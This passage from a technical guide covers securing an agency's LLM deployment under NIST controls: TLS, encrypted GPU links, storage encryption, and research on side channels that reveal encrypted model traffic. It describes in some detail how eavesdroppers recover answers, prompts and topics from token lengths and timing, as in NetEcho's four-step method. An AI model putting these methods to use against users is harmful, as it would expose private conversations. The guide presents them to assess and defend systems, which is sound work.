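2. The server picks a cipher and returns a temporary public key of its own. Each side combines its private key with the other's public key and gets the same secret, which an eavesdropper can't feasibly compute with an ordinary computer. Both sides encrypt everything after this point.
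3. The server sends its certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular name. It also signs a digest of the exchange so far, which proves that it holds the matching private key.
4. The client checks the signature, the name, the expiry date and whether it trusts the authority.
5. Each side sends a code computed over the whole exchange, so that both can detect tampering. They then exchange data in records, each with a tag that reveals any change.

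Without step 4, the client has an encrypted connection to an unknown party. Developers who test internal services with certificates they generated themselves often turn this check off to avoid an error message, and some forget to turn it back on. The traffic still looks encrypted in a network capture, but anyone who can redirect it can pose as the gateway and read every prompt.

In mutual TLS, the client and server both present certificates, whereas on an ordinary website only the server does. The inference server can then refuse every program except the gateway, even if the firewall rules contain a mistake. The Department of Education requires mutual authentication "whenever feasible" for critical software.

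Mutual TLS requires regular certificate renewal, because an expired certificate stops traffic. If seven components each have a 90-day certificate, one needs renewal about every 13 days. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires providers to automate certificate rotation.

SC-23, Session Authenticity, is about keeping each end of a session confident of the other's identity throughout. The threats NIST lists are man-in-the-middle attacks, session hijacking and the insertion of false information. TLS with proper certificate checks prevents much of this, but it doesn't stop someone from using a stolen session identifier. This is a random string that the application gives a caseworker's browser at login, and that the browser sends instead of the password until logout. A thief who copies it from the browser may be able to open the caseworker's conversation history from another computer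 over a valid TLS connection.

Three enhancements to SC-23 help, although none is in a baseline. SC-23(1) requires the system to invalidate session identifiers at logout, and SC-23(3) requires it to generate a unique, random identifier for each session. SC-23(5) limits the certificate authorities the system accepts. The benefits agency should accept only its own certificate authority for internal connections, since almost anyone can get a certificate from a public one.

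The agency should also disable 0-RTT, a TLS 1.3 option that lets a returning client send data in its first message. An attacker can capture that message and resend it. Repeating a search does little harm, but a repeated tool call might change a record twice.

### The DeepSeek iPhone app

In February 2025 the mobile-security company NowSecure (2025) published a test of DeepSeek's iPhone app, which had been the most downloaded app on Apple's store since January 25. The app sent some registration and device data over unencrypted HTTP. iOS normally blocks such connections, but the developers had turned that protection off for the whole app. When the testers intercepted the traffic, the app continued its setup, so an attacker on the network could have changed the data as well as read it.

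NowSecure also found code that used Triple DES, an obsolete cipher, with a key written into the app. Anyone who downloads the app can extract the key, so a stronger cipher would not have helped. The code also left out the initialization vector, a varying value that makes identical messages encrypt differently.

These findings don't show that outsiders could read people's chats in transit. NowSecure's list of network addresses shows the app using HTTPS for chat, history and login, although its summary mentions exposure of prompt data. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the app used Triple DES on parts of the responses from DeepSeek's servers. The one call NowSecure traced decrypted a user ID, and the function's name suggests it handled locally saved settings.

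The exposed device data could still help someone identify a user. NowSecure gives the example of a question about nanoparticles, which looks like homework from one user but is more interesting when it comes from an iPad registered to FirstNet, the US network for emergency services.

If an agency had supplied this app, it would have violated SC-8(1) by using plain HTTP, SC-23 by lacking authentication, SC-13 by its choice of cipher and SC-12 by using a fixed key. But an assessor who tested only the chat connection would have found nothing wrong, so the test has to cover everything the client sends, including traffic from analytics and device-registration code.

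### One prompt, hop by hop

The caseworker's question about housing benefit involves five kinds of connection in the example deployment. In the table, "readable" means readable by anyone who administers or has broken into the machine where TLS ends.

| Connection | Where TLS ends | What is readable there | What an assessor should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser to application server | The application server, or a load balancer in front of it | The question, the answer and the session identifier | Proof that plain HTTP fails, and that any load balancer encrypts the traffic again |
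| Application server to gateway | The gateway program | The full prompt, including the five passages, and the completion | A failed connection attempt without a client certificate |
| Application server to vector index | The index's server program | The question's embedding and the text of the passages | A capture of one search and its reply |
| Gateway to inference server | Often a small proxy on the inference server | The full prompt and the completion | Proof that other machines can't bypass the proxy |
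| Gateway to log store | The log store's server program | Every prompt and completion | A capture, and the certificate number of the cryptographic module |

Load balancers are a common weak point because many decrypt incoming traffic and forward it as plain HTTP. The user's browser still shows a secure connection when this happens. InfusionPoints noted that FedRAMP's stricter reading forced providers to encrypt the forwarded traffic too, which somewhat reduced performance.

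Even if all five connections pass, the prompt is still readable on four machines: the application server, the gateway, the inference server and the log store. The Department of Education requires "end-to-end encryption" for sensitive information that staff access remotely. In a messaging app, that phrase means that no server in between can read the message, but here it can only mean encryption from the browser to the application server. The agency's security plan should state this so that nobody assumes the servers can't read the prompt.

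*KSI-SVC-SNT Securing Network Traffic*, a third-party guide from myctrl.tools, suggests certificate inventories, network encryption maps and traffic flow diagrams as evidence. These can help find overlooked connections, but they may describe the intended design rather than the actual traffic. The assessor can test the traffic by typing an invented phrase into the assistant, capturing packets on all five connections and searching for the phrase. Any connection where the phrase appears isn't encrypted. For the others, the assessor still has to confirm that the capture contains a TLS handshake, because compression can hide the phrase and an embedding never contains it.

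The assessor should then place a test server with an untrusted certificate where the gateway should be. If the application connects to it anyway, someone has switched off the check in step 4. The assessor should also test any encryption that a cloud host supplies. According to myctrl.tools, earlier FedRAMP guidance made the provider responsible for verifying that such encryption was properly configured.

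### Inspection needs readable text

A filter that looks for hidden instructions in a passage, or for Social Security numbers in a completion, can't work on encrypted data. Inspecting traffic at the gateway under SC-7 is therefore in tension with encrypting it under SC-8. The Department of Education's standard requires both threat detection "at all layers of the stack" and encryption of every connection within the system.

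SI-4(10), Visibility of Encrypted Communications, addresses the conflict between encrypting traffic and monitoring it. The organization decides which encrypted traffic its monitoring tools must be able to read. Only the high baseline requires this enhancement.

TLS 1.3 limits how an organization can inspect encrypted traffic. With some older TLS configurations, a monitoring device that held a copy of the server's private key could decrypt traffic passively. TLS 1.3 uses temporary keys for every full handshake, so the server's private key isn't enough. In practice, an inspection device has to terminate the connection itself or get the session keys from one of the two endpoints.

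An agency can settle the conflict in several ways:

- The gateway decrypts each prompt, inspects it and encrypts it again for the next hop.
- The application and the inference server inspect the text before encryption and after decryption, and the gateway checks only credentials.
- The application encrypts the prompt with a key that only the inference server holds, and leaves just the routing information readable to the gateway.
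- For a chatbot on an outside website, a proxy at the network's edge issues its own certificates for that site, which the agency's computers trust.

In the last design, anyone who steals the proxy's signing key can impersonate any website to the agency's computers. Encrypting prompts past the gateway gives the best confidentiality, but the gateway can then neither filter nor log them. The benefits agency needs that log, so decrypting at the gateway suits it best. The agency should avoid adding another inspection device on the same path, because prompts could be stolen from that device too.

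SC-8(2), Pre- and Post-transmission Handling, applies to such places. It requires the organization to maintain the confidentiality or integrity of information, or both, while a component prepares it for transmission or receives it. NIST warns of disclosure at "protocol transformation points", a term that fits a model gateway. Neither NIST's baselines nor FedRAMP's classes include SC-8(2), so an agency can pass its assessment without considering these stages, when its prompts are easiest to copy. The attackers who stole prompts from three inference providers in 2026 seem to have taken them then.

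To meet SC-8(2), the benefits agency could turn off debug logging on the gateway, prevent the operating system from writing the gateway's memory to disk, and remove plug-ins it doesn't need. It should also record a digest of each prompt when it arrives at the gateway and when it leaves. If the digests differ and no approved filter changed the prompt, someone has tampered with the gateway.

### Is a locked room enough?

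Some engineers argue that traffic inside a locked data center doesn't need encryption. They say that guards and cameras protect the cables, and that expired certificates cause outages. NIST gives this argument some support. SC-8 allows physical protection, and SC-8(5) provides for a protected distribution system, which is a cable run with enough physical and electrical safeguards to carry even classified information unencrypted.

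SC-8(1) is stricter because NIST's 2020 revision removed its exception for information protected by "alternative physical safeguards". SC-8(3) and SC-8(4), on message headers and traffic patterns, still have a similar exception, so the removal looks deliberate. The moderate baseline includes SC-8(1), so the benefits agency could rely on locks alone only if it tailored the enhancement out and justified physical protection as a compensating control.

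Other rules still permit physical protection. The requirement for federal contractors, as quoted in Ancitus' *3.13.8 — Encrypt in Transit*, keeps the exception for physical safeguards. FedRAMP told providers to "encrypt or otherwise secure network traffic" in a version of *Service Configuration* that predates the June 2026 rules.

FedRAMP's earlier guidance let a provider choose SC-8(5) in place of SC-8(1) if the data stayed in a controlled access area or traveled through a hardened or alarmed cable run that began and ended in one. To qualify as a controlled access area, a site needed seven extra enhancements on physical access and monitoring, none of which is in NIST's baselines, so TLS would have been cheaper for most providers.

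Locks also don't stop an attacker who eavesdrops remotely. Someone who has broken into one server can often trick neighboring machines into sending their traffic through it, or take over a switch. The case for relying on locks is much stronger for links that never leave a single machine or rack.

### Links between GPUs and between inference servers

The eight GPUs in the agency's inference server exchange partial results over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. TLS doesn't cover this traffic, because it protects data that programs send through ordinary network connections. The volume is large. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, the GPUs typically combine their results twice in each of the 80 layers, and each time they exchange a list of 8,192 two-byte numbers per token:

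2 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.6 MB per token

A prompt of 3,000 tokens, or 12 KB of text, becomes about 7.9 GB of partial results. These are numbers computed from the text, so someone who also had the weights could probably recover text by testing which tokens produce the same numbers. The weights of a public base model would be a good starting point.

Encrypting NVLink within a single server adds fairly little protection. An attacker would have to open the machine to tap the link, and one who controls the machine's software may be able to read prompts from its memory anyway. But some of Nvidia's newer systems extend NVLink over cables to 72 GPUs in one rack, and a model too large for one machine sends its partial results across a network. Such networks often use remote direct memory access, in which the network card reads and writes memory without involving the operating system, so ordinary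 TLS software never handles the data. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, leaves traffic between machines unencrypted by default. According to its documentation, operators should put those machines on an isolated network.

KV caches also cross the network. Large services often process prompts on one group of machines and generate completions on another, because the two jobs strain the hardware differently. The first group then has to send the cache to the second. The caseworker's cache of just under 1 GB takes about 79 milliseconds to send at 100 Gbit/s. Encrypting it in software on one processor core at 4 GB per second would take about 246 milliseconds, roughly three times as long. The cache also needs integrity protection, because an altered cache would change the answer while the logged prompt still looked normal.

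Recent network cards avoid most of this delay by encrypting in hardware, usually with IPsec or MACsec. IPsec can protect data all the way from one machine to the other, but MACsec usually protects each Ethernet cable separately, so every switch along the way handles readable data. The agency would have to check that the card's cryptographic module is validated, as it does for software.

Nvidia's Hopper GPUs don't encrypt the NVLink connections between them, but the later Blackwell generation can in its confidential-computing mode. Nvidia advertises nearly the same throughput with this mode on as with it off, but buyers should check that claim by timing their own prompts both ways. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. This exclusion covers cable tapping, which is the most obvious reason to encrypt the link.

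### What SL5 requires of the same links

Thiergart and colleagues designed the SL5 Standard to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It requires all traffic that leaves a Weight Enclave for an area outside the secured zone to travel through a protected distribution system, even if the traffic is already encrypted, so an organization can't choose between encryption and physical protection.

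Inside an enclave, accelerators must encrypt everything they send over chip-to-chip links. To protect data from the host computer, an accelerator must also cut off the host's access to its memory before decrypting incoming data, and finish encrypting any output before restoring that access. Blackwell doesn't fully meet the standard's requirements, because its memory isolation depends on a protected environment on the host's processor and not on the accelerator alone.

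Between facilities, the standard requires at least two network encryptors in series, from different suppliers, each with a module validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher. An attacker then needs a flaw in both. If there were a 5% chance that the attacker knew a usable flaw in either product, and the flaws were independent, the chance for both would be

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

Products from different suppliers may not be independent, however. The standard defines different suppliers as different companies, but two companies can build their products on the same cryptographic library. A developer who wants the full benefit of using different suppliers should also ask each one which library and chips it uses.

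## What encrypted model traffic still reveals

TLS hides the content of a message but not its length or timing. This matters more for LLMs than for most software because LLM services usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model generates it. An eavesdropper who can't decrypt the stream can still see the size and arrival time of each of its many small messages. Engineers call these sizes and times a side channel when they reveal protected information.

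### How a stream gives away token lengths

Modern TLS ciphers add a fixed number of bytes to whatever they encrypt. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write this as

size(encrypted data) = size(original data) + C

where C is a constant. Suppose the benefits agency's assistant answers "Her benefit stops in May." The application server wraps each token in a message with 100 bytes of fixed fields, and TLS adds another 22, so C is 122 bytes per token. Tokens usually include the space before a word.

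| Token | Characters | Bytes on the network |
|---|---|---|
| "Her" | 3 | 125 |
| " benefit" | 8 | 130 |
| " stops" | 6 | 128 |
| " in" | 3 | 125 |
| " May" | 4 | 126 |
| "." | 1 | 123 |

An eavesdropper can learn C by using the service and looking at their own traffic. Subtracting it gives the lengths 3, 8, 6, 3, 4, 1. The last token is almost certainly a punctuation mark, since even the word "a" normally has a space in front of it. But "The meeting began at ten." produces the same lengths, so the eavesdropper needs another way to choose between the two sentences.

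Arrival times can help. Many inference servers use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. Predictable text then arrives in bigger groups than unusual text, so the rhythm of the stream depends on what it says. (Caches that several users share cause a separate timing leak inside the inference server.)

### Recovering the words

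Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (*What Was Your Prompt?*, 2024) were the first to reconstruct text from token lengths. They trained one language model to translate the token lengths of an answer's first sentence into English, and another to do the same for later sentences, using the guess at the previous sentence as context. This was easier because AI assistants started many answers with stock phrases.

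On 10,000 answers from GPT-4, the attack reconstructed 27% of the opening sentences very closely and got the topic right for 53%. It got the topic right for 38% of whole answers. It identified topics less often on subjects unlike its training data (28% of openings) and on OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs (about 18%).

"Getting the topic right" meant a similarity score above 0.5, a threshold that Weiss and colleagues chose after asking 100 people whether reconstructions captured the original's content or topic. The standard was loose enough that a sentence about alcohol and sleep counted as a successful reconstruction of one about alcohol and the liver.

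Most of the affected companies changed their systems in 2024, but later attacks got past some of the changes. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, tried to recover the user's prompt as well as the answer. Their attack has four steps:

1. The attacker sends thousands of questions to the same application and records the traffic that each one produces.
2. For a victim's conversation, the attacker looks up the recorded conversations with the most similar traffic.
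3. A language model on the attacker's machine writes an answer on the same subject, choosing only tokens that fit the observed lengths.
4. Another model guesses the prompt. The attacker sends the guess to the application, compares the new traffic with the victim's, and repeats the process with the better guesses.

The attack used about $55 in API fees and 150 hours of GPU time for 1,200 conversations. Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, but they count a conversation as recovered once its average similarity to the original reaches 50%. That threshold is easy to reach on their medical data. The prompts all followed one questionnaire, so the examples from step 2 already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity of meaning before the attack reconstructed anything.

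Their legal data is a better test. For answers from DeepSeek's own chatbot, character-by-character similarity rose from 0.42 for the retrieved examples to 0.90 after the attack, but for the prompts it rose only from 0.31 to 0.45. An eavesdropper can therefore recover much of an answer but far less of the question, although answers often repeat part of the question. Names and sums of money are probably the hardest to recover, because many of them fit the same lengths and the context rarely favors one.

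The most important finding for the benefits agency is that an application built on another organization's model can undo the provider's protection. A provider may group or pad the tokens it sends, but the agency's application server decrypts them, and if it then streams the text to the browser one token at a time, the token lengths are visible again. With GPT-4o, the attack reached a similarity of 0.49 for legal answers sent directly from the API and 0.86 for answers from a chatbot built on that API with a popular web framework.

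### Recognizing a topic

An eavesdropper, such as a government looking for dissidents, might only want to know who is asking about a forbidden subject. McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether encrypted traffic reveals a conversation's topic, using 28 models from major providers. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Then they trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations by their record sizes and arrival times.

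Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

High scores on a balanced test can be misleading when the topic is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about the target topic, and a detector catches half of those while wrongly flagging 0.01% of the others. Out of a million conversations, 100 are on the topic and 999,900 are not. The detector flags 50 of the former and about 100 of the latter, so its precision is

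50 / (50 + 100) ≈ 33%.

Two out of three people the detector flags never asked about the topic. For nine out of ten flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0006%, or one in 180,000.

McDonald and Bar Or project much better results at the same ratio of 10,000 to one. For 17 models they give a precision of 100% when the detector catches a fifth of the target conversations, and for eight of these precision is still 100% when it catches half. But for four other models it drops to exactly 10.5% at that point, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations would produce. The 100% figures therefore seem to mean that the detector raised no false alarms in a test of about that size. Such a test can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and at that rate only 5% of the alerts from a detector that catches half of the target conversations would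 be correct. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about these projections.

A specialized assistant, however, is easier to spy on than a general chatbot because its users discuss a few subjects over and over, so each subject is less rare. If one in 100 of the agency's conversations concerns suspected fraud, the detector described above is right 98% of the time. In a similar test by Zhang and colleagues, every conversation was about one of ten medical or legal topics, and their classifiers picked the right one 73–98% of the time, depending on the service, compared with 10% by chance.

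### Identifying the model, the kind of task and the work of agents

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first public benchmark of encrypted LLM traffic to cover both individual users and teams of agents. They sent 60 prompts to each of 10 models in 100 sessions, for a total of 60,000 interactions. The prompts came from six categories, such as summarization, code generation and mathematical reasoning. They also recorded traffic from teams of two to five agents on 10 kinds of task, including contract analysis and bug fixing.

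The abstract and introduction give higher accuracy figures than the results sections do.

| What the observer infers | Chance | Abstract | Results sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 models answered | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Which of 6 categories the prompt belongs to | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Which of 10 tasks a team of agents is doing | 10% | up to 90.7% | 85.3–86.0% |

The figures for models and agents are mainly balanced accuracy, which gives each model or task equal weight. The paper also gives two counts of the multi-agent runs, 2,838 in the abstract and 3,970 in the description of the data. These discrepancies don't change the main finding, because even the lower accuracy figures are far above chance.

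The test conditions favored the observer. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, so the traffic didn't have the irregular delays of the public internet or of a service busy with other customers. The observer also knew the six possible categories and where each conversation began and ended. A real user's prompt might fit none of them, and the classifier would still assign it to one.

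The 67.4% figure for prompt categories comes from the answers alone. Prompt length also helps reveal the category, because a request to summarize a document usually includes the document. Traffic from the user to the model was enough to identify the category 51.7% of the time.

An observer who sees the traffic of only one agent in a multi-agent system can often identify the team's task. A classifier did so 66.5% of the time when all the agents talked to one another, and 78% of the time when a central planner coordinated them. But when researchers trained the classifier on one of these arrangements and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, so an attacker benefits from knowing how the target has organized its agents.

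### What the defenses achieve and cost

A service can disguise its stream by changing message sizes, timing or both. McDonald and Bar Or measured three defenses on GPT-4o mini, which was easy to attack and hard to protect. The scores are for recognizing the money-laundering question.

| Defense | Score before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding: add text of random length to each message | 97.5% → 92.9% | More bandwidth |
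| Grouping: send five tokens at a time | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears in steps |
| Dummy messages: insert fake ones at random intervals | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Padding was tested on live traffic from Microsoft's Azure service, but the other two defenses were only simulated. Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most models, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already sent about 18 tokens at a time, still had a score of 84%.

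These reductions look small, but McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. Their conclusion is plausible for rare topics, where a slight rise in false alarms ruins the detector's precision, but less reassuring for a specialized assistant.

How well padding works also depends on the inference server. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, padding left the attacker with little more than the number of tokens that arrived together. From those counts, the attacker identified about 11% of topics for GPT-4o, barely above the 10% expected by chance. For DeepSeek, which generates several tokens per step, the attacker identified 73% of medical topics and 54% of legal ones.

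None of these four studies measured random delays. Such delays blur the timing of a stream, but they leave the sizes unchanged and slow every answer.

If the service sends the whole answer at once instead of streaming it, an eavesdropper sees only the answer's total size and how long it took, not the token lengths. Pouryousef and colleagues didn't test this defense, but a classifier they trained only on the total volume of the answers identified the prompt category 37% of the time. A complete answer therefore still leaks something unless the service pads it. The user also has to wait. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer appears after ten seconds instead of almost immediately.

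Changing the model's behavior helps less. When Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions before and after each prompt, the accuracy of model identification fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, reduced it to between 75% and 89%. An attacker could probably regain some of the lost accuracy by training on traffic with the new settings. McDonald and Bar Or found that temperature did not significantly affect topic recognition.

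### Why hiding one feature isn't enough

Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that hiding only packet sizes, or only timing, leaves the strongest signal exposed. Their classifier still identified the model about 96% of the time after they removed either the size features or the timing features. The most useful features described bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction.

That comparison somewhat understates the effect of padding, because the burst features include the number of bytes in each burst, which padding would also change. The experiment with agents is a better guide. Removing every size-based feature cut accuracy in identifying the task from about 86% to between 54% and 59%. Padding would probably help a lot, but the timing and order of the messages would still allow accuracy more than five times that of chance.

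The strongest defense gives every stream the same pattern. The benefits agency's application server could send one 512-byte record every tenth of a second, starting when the question arrives and using padding whenever it has no text to send. After the answer ends, the server would keep sending records until the next multiple of ten seconds, so an eavesdropper would learn only roughly how long the answer took. The browser would also have to pad the question to a standard size.

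With 100 caseworkers receiving answers at once, this needs

100 × 10 × 512 × 8 ≈ 4.1 Mbit/s,

which is very little for an office network. Each piece of text arrives at most about a tenth of a second late. For a public chatbot with a million simultaneous users, the same scheme would take 41 Gbit/s, against 1.6 Gbit/s for the text alone, which helps explain why large providers prefer weaker defenses.

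Zhang and colleagues say that few applications pad their streams because padding changes the message format, which can break other software. TLS 1.3 avoids this problem because it can pad records itself, and OpenSSL has a setting that rounds record sizes up to a chosen multiple. The agency has to apply the setting wherever TLS ends, which may be a load balancer rather than the application server.

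Padding here also avoids a conflict with the limit on outgoing data that protects the weights. If the inference server padded its answers, the agency would have to raise the cap on that server's connection, and a thief could use the extra capacity to steal the weights. Grouping tokens on that connection is safer because it adds no traffic.

### Which providers have acted

Weiss and colleagues notified the affected companies in February 2024. Most fixed their systems within a month, but four, including Anthropic, did not reply to messages sent over six weeks. That March, Cloudflare, a network services company, added random padding to traffic from the models it hosts and from its AI gateway.

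McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never answered. Apart from the test of Microsoft's padding, all the scores in *Whisper Leak* are for services before these fixes.

Customers can't assume that a provider's chatbot and its API have the same protection. Zhang and colleagues found in October 2025 that the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grouped and padded their output, but they knew of only one company, Cloudflare, that said it padded its API. McDonald and Bar Or, however, cite an August 2025 update to OpenAI's programming library as evidence that OpenAI's API uses padding too. An agency can test its own service by recording a few streams and checking whether message sizes still follow token lengths.

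### What SC-8(3) and SC-8(4) add

A service that streams one token at a time over properly configured TLS satisfies SC-8(1), because NIST names TLS as a suitable mechanism. NIST put traffic patterns in a separate enhancement, which suggests that it didn't mean the basic control, SC-8, to cover them. One could still argue that the service fails SC-8, since an eavesdropper can reconstruct most of an answer from those patterns.

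SC-8(3) covers cryptographic protection for message externals, which include headers and routing information, according to myctrl.tools' *SC-8(3) Cryptographic Protection For Message Externals*. When a caseworker at home connects to the assistant, the network can usually see the server's address and often its name. A virtual private network (VPN) hides both by sending everything through an encrypted tunnel to the agency. It also mixes the assistant's traffic with email and other data, which makes it harder to tell where a conversation starts. But an ordinary VPN roughly preserves the size and timing of the packets, so SC-8(3) alone doesn't close the side channel.

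SC-8(4), Conceal or Randomize Communications, fits the problem much better. It requires cryptographic mechanisms to "conceal or randomize communication patterns", which include the frequency and amount of communication. myctrl.tools' *SC-8(4) Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity* recommends encrypting links and transmitting in "continuous, fixed, or random patterns". The 512-byte scheme is a fixed pattern. Random padding arguably qualifies too, but it lowered the score for GPT-4o mini only from 97.5% to 92.9%, so an agency could meet the wording of SC-8(4) and still leak topics.

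Both enhancements allow physical protection as an alternative, which could work for a cable inside a guarded building but not for a caseworker's home internet connection.

No NIST baseline includes either enhancement, as the control list on myctrl.tools shows. They appear mainly in rules for classified information. The US Defense Department selects both at Impact Level 6, its level for cloud services holding information classified up to Secret. Canada lists SC-8(4) in its security profile for Secret information. A civilian agency has to decide for itself whether to add them.

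SC-8(4) is worth adding when all of the following are true:

- Someone outside the organization, or an employee without access to the conversations, can observe the connection.
- The topic of a conversation would be harmful to reveal even without its exact words.
- The service streams its answers, or their total length differs noticeably from one topic to another.

Grouping tokens is probably enough for the agency's office staff, because they use a wired internal network that an eavesdropper would first have to break into. Caseworkers who use the assistant from home or over public Wi-Fi meet all three conditions, and the agency should add SC-8(4) for their connections. Adding SC-8(3) for these caseworkers is also sensible, especially since many agencies already give remote staff a VPN.

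If the agency's assistant sends prompts to an outside provider, that connection needs the same treatment, and the agency can require padding from the provider under SA-9. This protection matters even more when agents make the calls, because they send many requests for each task, which gives an observer more traffic to analyze.

An assistant for the public deserves more thought than its impact level might suggest. Suppose an agency rates one low because it answers questions from published leaflets. A user asks it about emergency housing for people leaving a violent partner, and her partner controls the home router. Her question is private even though the leaflet is public. Padding the responses or sending each answer whole instead of streaming it would be a very small burden for the agency here.

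To assess SC-8(4), the agency should test the traffic as an attacker would. A tester could ask the assistant several hundred questions on ten topics, train a classifier to identify the topic from the encrypted traffic, and try it on new questions about the same topics. If the classifier's accuracy is well above the 10% expected from guessing, the agency needs to make the traffic more uniform, even if its security plan already includes padding.

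## Encrypting stored weights, logs and caches

SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest, applies once a prompt reaches the gateway's disk. The organization specifies which information to protect. SC-28(1) calls for cryptography to prevent disclosure and modification, and the organization specifies the information and the components or media that hold it. Under SC-28(2), Offline Storage, the organization moves the information it specifies from online storage to a secure offline location. CSF Tools' *SC-28* shows that no baseline includes SC-28(2).

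NIST defines information at rest as information that is on a system component and is neither in process nor in transit. The type of device and the frequency of access don't matter, so a KV cache stored on disk for only ten minutes counts. System data such as firewall rules and authentication information also counts, which for an LLM would include the gateway's filter rules and its credentials for the models.

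### Which information at rest

The U.S. Department of Education fills the blank with "all sensitive information" and lists the media this covers, including hard disks, USB drives, shared folders and databases. It also extends SC-28(1) to its low-impact systems. This wording covers everything sensitive, but an administrator who finds a folder of unlabeled numbers may not recognize that it is sensitive. The benefits agency could keep the broad wording and attach a list of what it covers.

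| Stored item | Approximate size | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights | 140 GB | The model, with possible traces of case decisions |
| Adapter from fine-tuning | 66 MB | Everything the fine-tuning added |
| Training checkpoint | 980 GB each | The weights and the optimizer's running averages |
| Vector index | 6 GB | Embeddings and passages from case notes |
| Gateway log | 15 GB of prompts a year | Every prompt and completion |
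| Conversation histories | Smaller than the log | Questions and answers, by caseworker |
| Traces at a monitoring vendor | Up to the size of the log | Copies of prompts, outside the agency |
| KV caches on disk | 1 GB per prompt | Data computed from the prompt |
| Container images | Several GB | Software, and sometimes weights or keys |
| Crash dumps and swap files | Up to the size of main memory | Whatever a program was working on |
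| Backups | All of the above | Older copies of everything |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that some fine-tuning methods train while leaving the original model unchanged. A common method, LoRA, adds two thin matrices beside each large matrix it adapts. Suppose the agency adapts two matrices in each of the model's 80 layers, and the thin matrices have a width of 16:

80 × 16 × [(8,192 + 8,192) + (8,192 + 1,024)] × 2 bytes ≈ 66 MB

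The agency may merge the adapter into the 140 GB model file and leave the original adapter in a training folder. A thief needs only the adapter, because the base model is free to download. At the 160 kbit/s cap, stealing the adapter would take 55 minutes, compared with 81 days for the full model.

Checkpoints are copies that training software saves so it can resume after a failure. If the agency retrains all the weights instead of using an adapter, a typical checkpoint takes 14 bytes per weight, or 980 GB. Because checkpoints are so large, engineers often put them on cheap temporary storage and then forget them. Old checkpoints that the agency wants to keep are good candidates for SC-28(2), since no running system needs them.

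Monitoring tools record each step of a request in traces, which often include the full prompt, and many of these tools send the traces to the vendor's cloud. The agency's firewall rules would block that traffic unless someone added an exception for it. Container images package a program with the files it needs. They consist of layers, and deleting a file in a later layer leaves it readable in the earlier one, so an image may still contain an encryption key that a developer removed.

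If the inference server saved the KV cache for each of the agency's 5,000 daily prompts, it would write 4.9 TB a day from 60 MB of text. Nobody needs these caches after a restart, so the server can encrypt them with a random key that it keeps only in memory. The caches then become unreadable when the server shuts down.

### Disk, storage service or application

NIST lets an organization encrypt whole components or media, or individual files, records and fields. In practice, the organization can do this in three places. Disk encryption, done by the drive itself or the operating system, covers everything on the drive. A storage service can encrypt each file when it receives it and decrypt it for anyone with permission. The application can also encrypt the data before sending it to storage.

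| Attacker | Disk | Storage service | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a drive taken from the rack | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Cloud operator's staff | Not stopped | Stopped only if they can't use the keys | Stopped, if neither the keys nor the application are in the operator's cloud |
| Intruder whose account can read the storage | Not stopped | Stopped only if the account can't use the keys | Stopped |
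| Intruder using the application's own account | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Disk encryption protects lost, stolen or discarded drives, though it would not have protected DeepSeek's open database. It also covers files that nobody thought to list, such as swap files and crash dumps, so it belongs on every machine, even those with another layer of encryption.

When the storage service encrypts files, an intruder needs permission to use the key as well as permission to read the storage. If the agency lets every account that can read the log folder also use the log key, the second permission adds almost no protection. An assessor can test whether the permissions are separate by trying to read a file from an account with storage access but no key access.

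SA-9(6), Organization-Controlled Cryptographic Keys, requires an organization to keep exclusive control of the keys for encrypted material that it stores in or sends through an external system, such as one run by a cloud operator. NIST suggests encrypting the data before it leaves the organization and decrypting it on return. This works for backups and archived logs, but not for agency prompts that a monitoring vendor has to display, because the vendor needs readable text.

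Application encryption can also limit what an intruder gets from the gateway. Each day the gateway obtains a new data key for its log, and at midnight it erases the plaintext copy of that key. If the gateway has permission to create keys but not to decrypt old ones, an intruder who takes it over can read that day's log and everything that arrives later, but not logs from earlier days. Investigators use a separate account that can decrypt the old keys. Nobody, including developers, can search the old logs without that account.

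### Encrypting the 140 GB file

AES-GCM is the usual choice for encrypting files. AES by itself encrypts 16 bytes at a time. GCM extends it to longer files by encrypting a counter and combining each result with the next 16 bytes of data. It also computes a tag, a short code that lets the reader detect any change to the file.

The counter has 32 bits and GCM reserves two of its values, so one message can hold at most

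(2³² − 2) × 16 bytes ≈ 68.7 GB,

which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. NIST states the same limit as 2³⁹ − 256 bits. As a single file, the agency's model therefore needs at least three messages.

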